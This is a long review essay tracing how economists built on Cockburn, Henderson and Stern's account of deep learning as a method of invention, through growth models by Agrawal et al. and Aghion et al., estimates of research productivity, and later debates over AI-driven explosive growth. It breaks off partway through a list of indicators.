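# How economists took up Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's account of AI as a method of invention

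## What the 2017 paper claimed about AI and invention

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* is a paper by the economists Iain Cockburn of Boston University, Rebecca Henderson of Harvard and Scott Stern of MIT on how AI may affect research and development. They presented a draft in Toronto in September 2017, at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. They published it as a working paper in 2018 and as a chapter in the conference volume in 2019. The paper focuses on deep learning, the branch of AI that fits neural networks with many layers to large amounts of data. Most economic work on AI at the time extrapolated from two decades of automation and focused on jobs. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggested that the effect on invention might eventually be larger than the effect on jobs, because deep learning could be a new method of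 invention that works in almost any field.

### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

The paper joins two older ideas. One is the general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed in 1995. A technology qualifies if it is used in many sectors, prompts further invention in them, and keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor is a standard example, since it changed factories, farms, shops and house-building. Better motors make it worthwhile to design new machines around them, and sales to the makers of those machines fund further improvements to the motors. But an inventor in one sector receives little of the gain to other sectors, so firms tend to invest too little in both the technology and the inventions that build on it.

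The other idea comes from Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn. Breeders self-pollinate corn for four or more years to get feeble inbred lines. Crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some of the crosses outdo the original varieties. Researchers knew this by 1908 but could not sell hybrid seed, because it had to grow on the feeble inbred parents and so was scarce and expensive. In 1918 Donald F. Jones, at an agricultural station in Connecticut, proposed crossing two crosses, the "double cross", which made the seed practical. In *Hybrid Corn*, a Chicago dissertation that shares its title with an *Econometrica* article from the same autumn, Griliches (1957) called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". No one hybrid suited every place, but breeders had a way to make a good one for each.

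Griliches used the phrase to explain why good hybrid corn reached the South later than Iowa. Iowa farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940, yet good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, according to Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. But breeders had to develop them separately for each locality, and seed companies went first where they expected the largest profits.

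Cockburn and colleagues use Griliches's phrase more hopefully than he did. They define an invention of a method of invention (IMI) as a research tool or practice that provides a new way to make many inventions, so its economic effect can far exceed that of any single product. In the conference draft, they noted that such a tool would spread unevenly because people would differ widely in how well they could adapt it. They left this point out of the introduction to the published chapter, which is a pity, since it was Griliches's main reason for coining the phrase. If deep learning resembles hybrid corn, its gains should arrive one field at a time, after much work adapting it to each.

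An IMI changes what researchers try to do, whereas an ordinary research tool only makes an existing routine cheaper or better. The chapter's best example is the optical lens. Lenses had a direct use in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they let researchers study things that nobody could study before. In the language of growth theory, they altered the idea production function, the equation that relates the rate of new ideas to researchers, capital and existing knowledge. (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose growth model for the same conference comes up later, call it the knowledge production function.) According to the chapter, a technology that is only general-purpose produces innovation in many sectors but doesn't change that function.

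A technology can change how research is done without being useful in many fields. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how biomedical scientists work but has no evident use in aerospace engineering. Hybridization may also be a narrow method. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, say it is not very general because it applies only to corn breeding, although Cockburn and colleagues say it extended to other crops.

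### Where deep learning sits

The chapter sorts AI technologies by these two properties.

| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not an IMI** | Industrial robots | Sense-and-react robots, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **An IMI** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for fMRI brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot makes goods by repeating a programmed task in a controlled space. Robots that sense and react to their surroundings could spread widely beyond the factory, but they too would mostly do production work. The algorithms behind functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gave brain research a new kind of experiment but have little use outside it. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern classify only deep learning as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They left symbolic systems, the older approach to AI based on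 explicit rules and logic, out of their table because they judged that work on them had stalled.

Cockburn and colleagues filled in these cells by judgement, and they admit exceptions such as space probes, which are robots that planetary science depends on. Their case for the bottom right-hand cell rests largely on Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active, so that chemists could choose drug candidates before testing them. By the company's own assessment, its networks "far surpass" docking software, the usual computer method for screening molecules. Cockburn and colleagues state that no drug found by such methods had yet reached the market. (Atomwise announced its first AI-driven candidate for clinical development in 2023, six years after the conference.) The example illustrates how the idea production function might change but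 does not show that it had changed.

### The evidence from papers and patents

To test the argument, Cockburn and colleagues counted AI publications and patents. They searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly journals, for a list of AI keywords and kept 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015. They used the keywords to sort these by branch of AI, with 61% in learning, 22% in robotics, 12% in symbolic systems and the rest in AI in general. They also found 13,615 US patents granted from 1990 to 2014, partly by patent class and partly by searching titles for the same keywords.

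The main finding was that the number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated while the number in journals of other fields climbed steeply. After 2009 applied papers increased in both robotics and learning, but more steeply and for longer in learning. Applied learning papers more than doubled in seven years, to just under half of all AI papers. By the end of 2015 nearly two-thirds of all AI papers were published outside computer science. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern estimated that share by scaling up nine months of data. Researchers outside the United States produced most of the initial upswing.

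The chapter then compares the papers of 2004–06 with those of 2013–15, field by field. A selection:

| Field | Learning papers, 2004–06 | Learning papers, 2013–15 | Growth, learning | Growth, robotics | Growth, symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% | 97% | 13% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% | 20% | -13% |
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% | 348% | 109% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 105% | 525% | 216% |
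| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% | 135% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | -1% | 78% | 11% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% | -8% | 36% |

The argument that learning is a general technology and robotics a narrow one fits biology and medicine well. Papers on learning more than doubled in both fields, growing faster than papers on robotics or symbolic systems. The argument fits physics and materials science badly, because papers on robotics and symbolic systems grew faster there than papers on learning, though from much smaller numbers (robotics papers in materials science went from 36 to 225).

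Up to 2014, the spread of learning systems across fields was much clearer in journals than in patents. Robotics accounted for about 40% of the AI patents and learning systems for 28%, slightly fewer than symbolic systems. About 77% of all AI patents fell into computing categories and only 2% into medical ones. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern found that learning patents were growing faster in the last few years of the data, and they expected more to follow because patent offices take time to examine applications.

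### What the counts cannot establish

A count of papers measures how many researchers use a method and where, but not their research productivity, which is the new ideas or technical progress they get per unit of effort. If papers using neural networks doubled in medicine, each research team might be discovering more than before, or the teams might have swapped one statistical technique for another and be discovering about as much. The counts would look the same in both cases. They would also look much the same if medical researchers were publishing more papers of all kinds, since the comparison does not adjust for each field's overall growth.

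So the evidence bears on the claim that deep learning is a general-purpose technology, but hardly at all on the claim that it is an invention of a method of invention (IMI). It is incomplete even for the first claim, because it shows that deep learning grew and spread but not whether advances in one sector fed back into the core technology. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern thought it was far too early to look for that feedback. In *Artificial intelligence in science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022) later separated the two issues, studying first whether neural networks were spreading through the sciences and then how they influenced discovery.

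The chapter sorts papers by keyword, and some of the keywords are in questionable categories. Natural language processing and pattern recognition are listed under symbolic systems, and computer vision under robotics, yet the chapter's own account of the deep learning breakthrough relies on ImageNet, an image recognition contest. Some of the growth credited to robotics may therefore be growth in deep learning, which could explain part of the awkward result in physics and materials science. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern also dropped the 2,284 papers that combined the three branches. The learning category may also include papers that don't belong there, because its keywords include "decision-making", a phrase used in many medical and economics papers that don't involve neural networks, and "Logic Theorist", the name of a 1950s program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols.

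Later researchers built narrower measures for this reason. Bianchini and colleagues found even the "learning" category too broad for isolating deep learning, and trained a language model on abstracts to find better search terms. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, used an algorithm instead of keywords to detect topics in the abstracts of preprints. They tested whether deep learning was growing rapidly, spreading into new fields and having an impact there, and concluded that it qualifies as a general-purpose technology. But their preprints came from computer science and the machine-learning part of statistics, so the "new fields" were mostly neighbouring ones.

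Cockburn and colleagues call their discussion "largely speculative" and say that the counts support "at least one" of their hypotheses, the general-purpose one. The conference draft went further, conceding that nobody had yet developed systematic evidence for the other.

Matthew Mitchell, their discussant at the conference, raised a different doubt. In *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"* (Mitchell 2019), he thought it unclear whether AI was a technology for innovation or a very efficient means of imitation. Machine learning identifies what has worked and exploits it, which is a sophisticated sort of mimicry. For example, a news aggregator that picks stories for each reader is a new service, but some publishers say it infringes their copyright. Mitchell answered that AI is both innovation and imitation, and that the mix matters for policy. Inventors usually need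 less patent and copyright protection where AI makes innovation cheaper, but they need more where it makes copying cheaper. His objection also applies to the evidence, because a paper that uses a neural network to reproduce known results more cheaply counts as much as one that finds something new.

### Claims that later evidence can test

The chapter's predictions are more specific than its data, and most of them are open to checking.

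1. Deep learning will spread across many fields of research and industry. The publication counts were a first test of this.
2. Search will become cheaper, and capital will replace skilled research labour. Much research is a search through many candidates, with a high labour cost for each one tried. The economists Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev had modelled it this way in 1976, and Evenson and Kislev (2005) applied the model to the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution. If a trained network can screen candidates for almost nothing, laboratories should spend more on AI and less on specialists.
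3. Researchers will take on problems that used to be intractable, as astronomers did once they had telescopes. This comes closest to the core of the IMI claim, since cheaper search alone would only speed up the old routine.
4. The resulting growth could "eclipse" the near-term effects on jobs, organisations and productivity. The chapter offers no model or estimate here. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, and separately Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, wrote growth models for the same conference that bear on it.
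5. Companies that gather data early will gain a lasting advantage. The algorithms were public in 2017 but much of the data was not, and a firm with more data makes better predictions. Mitchell added that a successful product also generates new data, like a hammer that produces its own nails. Against this, the authors saw many entrants in most applications, among them probably more than twenty firms doing serious research on autonomous vehicles.
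6. Research careers and expertise will suffer. If a newcomer can get results from a trained network, fewer people will spend years mastering a subject, and replacing skilled technical staff could "break science" in some fields by removing the jobs that make long training worthwhile.
7. Science will get more prediction with less understanding of causes. Cockburn and colleagues imagine a network that works out the double helix of DNA from X-ray images at very little cost. It would probably still take a person with a broad knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggests how heredity works.

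## Two growth models from the same conference, 2017–2019

Two other chapters from the Toronto conference put AI into the idea production function, but only one took up Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's paper. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) call their chapter, *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, "closest in spirit" to that paper and offer "a suggested formalization" of its key idea. They quote its account of what an IMI does and borrow its fMRI example. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, started from older models of automation in ordinary production. Their reference list includes a 2017 draft of the Agrawal chapter but not Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's paper. The two groups did talk, since each thanks a member of the other in its acknowledgements, but the Aghion chapter is a parallel treatment and not a response. A later work that cites only that chapter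 has therefore not taken up the IMI idea.

### Searching for useful combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat a new idea as a combination of old ones, as Martin Weitzman did in 1998. Most combinations are worthless, and there are too many to try. Their model has one parameter for each of two ways AI can help. Some tools find relevant knowledge, such as BenchSci, which searches scientific papers for evidence on which antibodies work in experiments. Others, such as the networks of Atomwise and Deep Genomics, predict which combinations will succeed. Deep Genomics' networks predict how a change in DNA affects a cell.

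The first parameter, φ, measures access to knowledge. If the world has A ideas, one researcher can reach A^φ of them, where φ lies between 0 and 1. With A = 100 and φ = 0.5, that is 10 ideas. With 10,000 ideas it is 100, which is more than before but only 1% of the total instead of 10%. Economists call this shrinking share the burden of knowledge. Each idea within reach can be in a combination or out of it, so the researcher faces

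Z = 2^(A^φ)

combinations, or 1,024 in the example with 100 ideas.

The second parameter, θ, measures how well researchers can search those combinations. Discoveries per researcher are proportional to

(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

As θ approaches 0, this term approaches the natural logarithm of Z, about 6.9 in the example. Discoveries then rise only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach, as if the researcher started from something that works and changed one ingredient at a time. At θ = 0.2 the term is 15, so a researcher with the same 10 ideas makes more than twice as many discoveries.

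Good prediction also makes teamwork more valuable. If two researchers each know 10 ideas, with no overlap, and pool them, they face about a million combinations. At θ = 0.2 the pair's term is 75, compared with a total of 30 if they work apart. As θ approaches 0, the gain from pooling disappears, because the total approaches about 13.9 either way.

To get from one researcher to the whole economy, the model multiplies the term by L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ, at most 1, allows for people who duplicate each other's discoveries. When θ is 0, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to L^λ / A^(1−φ). It can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows with the population at rate n, the long-run growth rate must be

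λn/(1 − φ).

This result comes from a growth model that Charles Jones, who co-wrote the other chapter, published in 1995. Income per person grows at the same rate. With 1% population growth and no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. In this model, a better search engine for papers therefore raises growth permanently.

A better prediction tool raises the growth rate only for a time. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ drifts back towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any tool to handle. Growth then returns to its old rate, though the economy keeps the extra ideas.

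They chose this assumption partly for convenience, to avoid growth rates that rise without bound. If θ instead settles at any positive number, growth eventually becomes explosive, though a weaker tool (a smaller θ) delays this. For example, with φ = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate at θ = 0.2 falls until the world has about 130 ideas and then rises. At θ = 0.02, it falls until there are about 13,000 ideas.

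The modellers' assumptions therefore produce the contrast between a temporary gain from prediction and a permanent gain from access. They let θ decline but hold φ fixed, although a growing mass of papers might make search engines less effective too. They test neither assumption in the chapter. This matters for the IMI claim because deep learning contributes mainly to θ in this model, and the assumption about θ determines its long-run effect.

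### Handing research tasks to machines

Aghion, Jones and Jones divide research into many tasks, such as ordering supplies, running experiments and analysing data. People do some and machines do the rest. The tasks are complements (the elasticity of substitution between them is below one), so plenty of data analysis can't make up for a lack of experiments. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. William Baumol made a similar point about whole economies in 1967, arguing that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of spending, while the slow ones come to dominate it.

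Let m be the share of research tasks that machines do, K the stock of capital and S the number of researchers. In this model φ is again the exponent on existing knowledge, but it can be negative, in which case past discoveries make new ones harder. As capital piles up, the machines' tasks stop holding anything back and the human tasks become the bottleneck. The number of new ideas per year is then roughly proportional to

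A^φ × C × S,

where C measures how far automation stretches the researchers. C rises with m because the same people can crowd onto fewer tasks.

Suppose machines take over a batch of tasks once and automation then stops. The growth rate of ideas is proportional to CS/A^(1−φ), so it jumps along with C. If φ is below 1, the extra ideas then raise the denominator, and growth falls back to its earlier rate. Economists call this a level effect, and it can be large. With an elasticity of 0.5 and φ = 0.5, handing half the tasks to machines multiplies C by 4 and, in the long run, the stock of ideas by 16.

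If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks every year, C keeps growing. Long-run growth becomes

(g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ),

where g_C and g_S are the growth rates of C and of the number of researchers. Even a fixed number of researchers can now sustain growth, since automation keeps concentrating them on fewer tasks.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives a simple numerical version in which no task can replace another. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks a year, so the labour available for each human task grows by 3% a year. Each step of technical progress takes twice as much work as the last. A step takes a century without automation and 23 years with it. After a century of automation, people do only about 10% of their original tasks, but progress is no faster than when automation began.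 In the formula above, with φ = 0.5, automation raises growth from 1.4% to a constant 6% a year.

In this case, growth depends on how fast research is being automated, not on how much of it machines already do. Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when machines took over one research task after another while overall growth was steady or slowing. The fit is only loose, because under the formula steady automation should have made growth faster than it would otherwise have been. Something else must have offset that effect, such as ideas getting harder to find.

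Whether growth becomes explosive depends mostly on how easily one task can replace another:

| Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | Effect of a single round of automation | What explosive growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Level gain, if φ is below 1 | Machines do every research task, and φ is above 0 |
| Exactly one | Permanently faster growth | Machines do a large enough share of tasks |
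| Above one | No round of automation needed | Ordinary accumulation of capital |

Aghion and colleagues regard the first row as the natural case, partly because the third would give explosive growth without any automation of research. In the first row, full automation makes growth accelerate so fast that income becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens because machines make ideas, ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more machines, and no step in this loop has to wait for people. Automating only 99% of the tasks would not make growth accelerate at all.

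The middle row is less strict. Let a be the share of tasks that machines do in making ordinary goods, and σ the strength with which new ideas raise output. Growth explodes if

σm / [(1 − a)(1 − φ)] > 1.

Aghion and colleagues set a, m and φ all to one half. The left-hand side is then 2σ, and growth explodes if σ is above one half. With σ = 1 and machines doing the same share of tasks in research and production, the threshold is a third of the tasks when φ = 0.5 and two-thirds when φ = −1. In a copy of the chapter with his corrections, Charles Jones marks one step in the proof of this result as wrong, though the result still holds. He credits a correct proof to Philip Trammell and links to another, which he calls "elegant", by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

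The chapter also gives reasons to doubt that growth would explode even if machines could do everything. Good ideas may run out. An AI system could absorb far more knowledge than any person, which would ease the burden of knowledge, but it would not add to the ideas left to discover, or "change what is in the pond". Physical limits may also hold growth back. The fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power plants improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. If output needs both, the slower improvement in power plants limits growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth has not accelerated despite the gains in computing power.

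### What each model keeps of the original idea

Agrawal and colleagues keep the idea of AI as a new way to search. A rise in θ lets researchers find things that were out of reach, much as lenses did for astronomers. But researchers remain indispensable because the model has no machines that could replace them, so it does not cover Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's prediction that laboratories would spend more on AI and less on skilled staff.

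Aghion and colleagues model AI as replacing researchers but leave out the new method of invention. Their list of research tasks is fixed, and a machine can only take over tasks that people already did. Many of their examples, such as typing papers and fetching material from libraries, are ordinary research tools in Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's terms. Yet a steady supply of such tools is enough to raise long-run growth in this model. That weakens the case for treating an IMI as special, at least for growth, since many ordinary tools might raise it as much as one invention like the telescope.

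Both models leave out much of what the 2017 paper was about. Neither treats data as an input that a company can own, so neither can show whether an early lead in data lasts. Neither has separate fields of science. Agrawal and colleagues quote the passage on how unevenly an IMI would spread, but their model uses a single θ for the whole economy.

Both papers cover incentives and institutions a little more fully. Agrawal and colleagues let the ease of forming research teams vary. Aghion and colleagues take automation as given in their main model, but they suggest that easier copying could push inventors from patents towards secrecy. In an appendix, they model innovation in two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. If the first step becomes very fast, each new product soon makes the last one obsolete, nobody can profit from the human step, and growth fades out. If machines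 can also do the second step, growth can again become explosive.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

In two follow-up papers, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl dropped the growth model and studied the research process itself. Both papers cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, and the first also cites Aghion, Jones and Jones. In both, AI only predicts which candidates will work, and somebody must still pay to test them.

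Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, rank all candidates by their predicted chance of success. A single parameter sets the accuracy of the predictions, from useless, where every candidate has the same predicted chance, to perfect, where all the successes are at the top of the list. If each success has separate value, the innovator tests every candidate whose expected payoff covers the cost of the test.

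Suppose a million candidates include 100 successes, each worth 1, and a new AI tool raises the accuracy parameter from 0.1 to 0.2. If a test costs 0.1, the formulas give 65 tests instead of 30 and a net gain of about 39. If a test costs 0.5, the net gain is only about 23. Expensive testing reduces the gain from better prediction and may put firms off buying the tool. Unreliable screening between prediction and the final test has a similar effect.

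The result can reverse when one success is enough, as with a single drug for a single target. Better predictions may then let the innovator run fewer tests, which makes the AI tool more attractive when tests are expensive. Agrawal and colleagues also return to the role of data, which their growth model left out. The AI tool is trained on records of past successes and failures, but researchers have little reason to publish failures and companies have good reason to hide them.

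In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) say they stopped modelling combinations of ideas because the AI tools of the time searched fixed spaces of molecules, proteins or code. They thought the earlier approach might suit AI with human-like general intelligence. In the new model, a researcher works down a ranked list of candidates and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate is too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost of testing it.

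For example, suppose a success is worth 1, a test costs 0.1, and the top three candidates have a 40%, 20% and 5% chance of success. The researcher will test at most two. The overall chance of success is 52%, the expected number of tests is 1.6 and the expected profit is 0.36. If a better model changes the candidates' chances to 70%, 15% and 2%, the overall chance of success rises to about 75%, the expected number of tests falls to 1.3 and the expected profit rises to about 0.62, even though the second candidate now looks less likely to succeed.

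How laboratories organise their tests also matters. It makes sense to run a batch in parallel and pay for all of them when each test takes years, but when tests are quick, it is better to run them one at a time and save money by stopping at the first success. Faster tests help sequential testing more, so laboratories tend to end up running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence.

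In the model, better predictions can move a laboratory from a slow research method to a fast one, but the switch takes costly investment and reorganisation, and a whole field could get stuck with the slow method. Agrawal and colleagues see this risk as a case for public funding. They mention the large grant that Canada made in April 2023 for "self-driving labs", in which an AI system picks the experiment, a robot runs it and the result improves the next prediction. The model does not estimate how many fields are stuck.

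Agrawal and colleagues' main prediction from the model is that researchers with access to AI prediction tools will discover more. They call it the Hassabis hypothesis, after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. Hassabis had listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: a space of possibilities too large to search in full, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Agrawal and colleagues add a fourth, that existing theory predicts poorly. The hypothesis is that many problems meet all four. In 2023 their best example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but they left open whether it was "a fluke or a harbinger".

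## The dispute over automated research and growth, 2022–2026

The growth models from Toronto show how AI could speed up research, but the modellers chose most of their parameter values for illustration. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated some of these values from data. They cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern for the idea that AI could be an invention of a method of invention, and their results are relevant to that paper's prediction that capital would replace skilled labour in research.

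### How much research depends on computing

Besiroglu and colleagues studied two computer vision tasks: classifying the images in ImageNet, and finding objects in COCO, a collection of pictures from Microsoft. They assumed that the number of new ideas per year is proportional to

A^φ × S^γ × K^β,

where A is existing knowledge, S the researchers' human capital and K the computing they use. If β is 0.15, 1% more computing gives 0.15% more new ideas.

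To measure new ideas, they compared the accuracy of each new vision model with that of the models its authors were trying to beat. They gave more weight to gains near the top of the scale, counting a rise from 80% to 90% twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. For computing, they estimated the number of calculations in the final training run. Human capital was harder to measure, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. The network had to compress the information about the authors into a single number, which they used as the measure of human capital.

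Estimates from 136 vision models were 0.15 to 0.18 for β and 0.28 to 0.30 for γ. A laboratory that spends efficiently in a competitive market would put β/(β + γ) of its budget into computing, which was 29% to 44% depending on the task and method. In 2020, American universities spent about 6% of their science and engineering research money on equipment and software. In physics, they spent about 15%.

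A higher capital share matters for growth because an economy can add computers faster than it can add researchers. More computing produces more ideas, ideas raise output, and some of the output pays for more computing. If the workforce grows at rate n, long-run productivity growth is

(β + γ)n/(1 − β − φ).

With φ = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and n = 1%, a capital share of 10% gives growth of about 1% a year. Besiroglu and colleagues' preferred estimates give 2.1 to 2.4%, about twice the American average of 1.2% since 1948. Growth would rise steeply at higher capital shares, reaching 8% a year at a share of 50% and exploding at 56%.

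The doubling depends heavily on how Besiroglu and colleagues set β and γ. They took γ = 0.4 from earlier studies, although their own estimate was about 0.3, and then raised β to match the capital share they had found. With their own estimates of both, the formula gives growth of only 1.2 to 1.5% a year. The capital share is also uncertain because human capital has no natural unit, as they admit, and measuring it on a different scale would change γ.

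Two vision tasks are also a narrow base for a claim about all research. Both have plenty of labelled data, which probably raises the return to computing. Besiroglu and colleagues answer that the same kinds of network work in many fields, and that companies will pay for data where the research is valuable enough. But vision differs more from other fields in how results are tested. Anyone can score an image classifier on a stored set of pictures, whereas a new drug needs laboratory work and trials. Oettl (2026) argues in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that an AI system can go through the whole cycle of software research thousands of times without touching the physical world, but can't do so for drugs or chips. The estimates are therefore a better guide to research on AI than to research in other fields that use AI.

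The estimates support half of the 2017 prediction. Laboratories that use deep learning should spend more of their budget on capital, but the data don't show them shedding skilled staff. In these estimates, human capital matters nearly twice as much as computing, and in the model, more computing makes each scientist more productive.

### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will matter most in research. Their 2025 post *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They are responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all singled out science as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett do not mention Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, but their argument applies equally to the 2017 claim that growth from AI-assisted research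 could "eclipse" the other effects.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that R&D would be AI's most valuable use. From 1988 to 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Of this, 0.8 points were growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra capital and better-qualified workers don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, based on a separate estimate that it accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth. Together, private and public R&D account for about 20% of labour productivity growth. Investment in capital accounts for about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

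This calculation understates R&D's long-run contribution. Better technology causes some of the investment, because more machines are worth buying when workers are more productive. If labour receives 60% of income, R&D's 0.4 points should eventually add about 0.27 points of growth through extra investment, which raises its share to about 35%, still well under half. Erdil and Barnett also try the opposite assumption, that R&D explains all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, they estimate that a 1% increase in R&D spending raises output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

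Their second argument is that an AI system able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. The others include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and planning long studies. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. These ratings are guesses. Some of the obstacles they saw, such as operating a computer and completing a long project, matter less for research than they did in early 2025 because AI agents have improved, but the physical tasks are a more lasting obstacle.

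Research on AI itself needs little physical work, so it could be an exception. AI systems might improve their own software, run more copies of themselves on the same chips and improve faster still. Erdil and Barnett expect that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop this loop. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power were the same in AI research, and the two had equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make the research only about five times faster until laboratories got more chips.

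Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated it for computer vision at close to one, which would allow runaway growth. But their method is an approximation that works best near one, and their data come from ordinary research teams, which are very different from a laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips.

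There are also good reasons to expect AI research to be among the first office jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn so much that even an expensive AI system could pay for itself. AI companies know the job well and hold years of records to train on, and few regulations require a person to do it. Research can succeed after many failures if one idea works, so a system that is often wrong but sometimes brilliant could still be useful. Research can also matter in ways that growth doesn't measure. A country that automated only chip design and weapons research might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more than its effect on GDP. These points don't refute the growth arithmetic, but they weaken the inference that research matters less.

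Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work of all kinds, according to the notes to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Both therefore have a commercial interest in broad automation.

### Feedback loops between sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model an "innovation network", in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In other words, each dollar spent on running AI models must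 eventually return more than a dollar of output.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues' summary of the work, starts from Aghion, Jones and Jones and does not cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern. Davidson and colleagues need only three kinds of number to check the condition: labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would only double the long-run growth rate, but 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Growth therefore rises slowly and then very steeply with the share of tasks AI takes over, as it does with the capital share in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula.

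The threshold is low partly because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in computer hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Erdil and Barnett's rule of thumb, to automate whatever employers now pay most for, does not account for this difference. But the model does not require research to be automated first, since automating ordinary work also strengthens the economic loop.

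In the most dramatic simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so the tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still explode with them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but this speed requirement is separate from the 13% threshold. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the explosion.

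Charles Jones, who co-wrote one of the conference models, expects bottlenecks to delay the gains for longer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers invert matrices at great speed, yet people must still decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. He and Davidson's group disagree less about the mechanism than about how soon that might happen. (Korinek now heads a research programme at the Anthropic Institute, though he worked on the paper while at the University of Virginia.)

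### Generative AI as a method of invention

None of these later growth models distinguishes an IMI from a large number of ordinary research tools. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, of the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is both a general-purpose technology and an IMI. They cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern as having asked the same question about earlier machine learning.

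Their definition is looser than the original. They define an IMI as something that makes R&D more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Some of their examples, such as reconstructing a remote galaxy from the image produced by an imperfect lens, would pass the 2017 test of letting researchers do something new. Others, such as generative AI that drafts grant applications and seminar slides, are ordinary tools in Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's terms. Baily and colleagues are unsure whether this drafting even saves time once someone has checked the result.

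They offer three main indicators that generative AI is changing research:

- **Patents.** The number of AI-related US patents began to climb in 2018 and soon reached a level 50% higher, where it has stayed since 2019.
- **Conversations with Claude.** Scientists account for a much larger share of requests to Anthropic's chatbot than of employment, and are nearly as heavy users as programmers.
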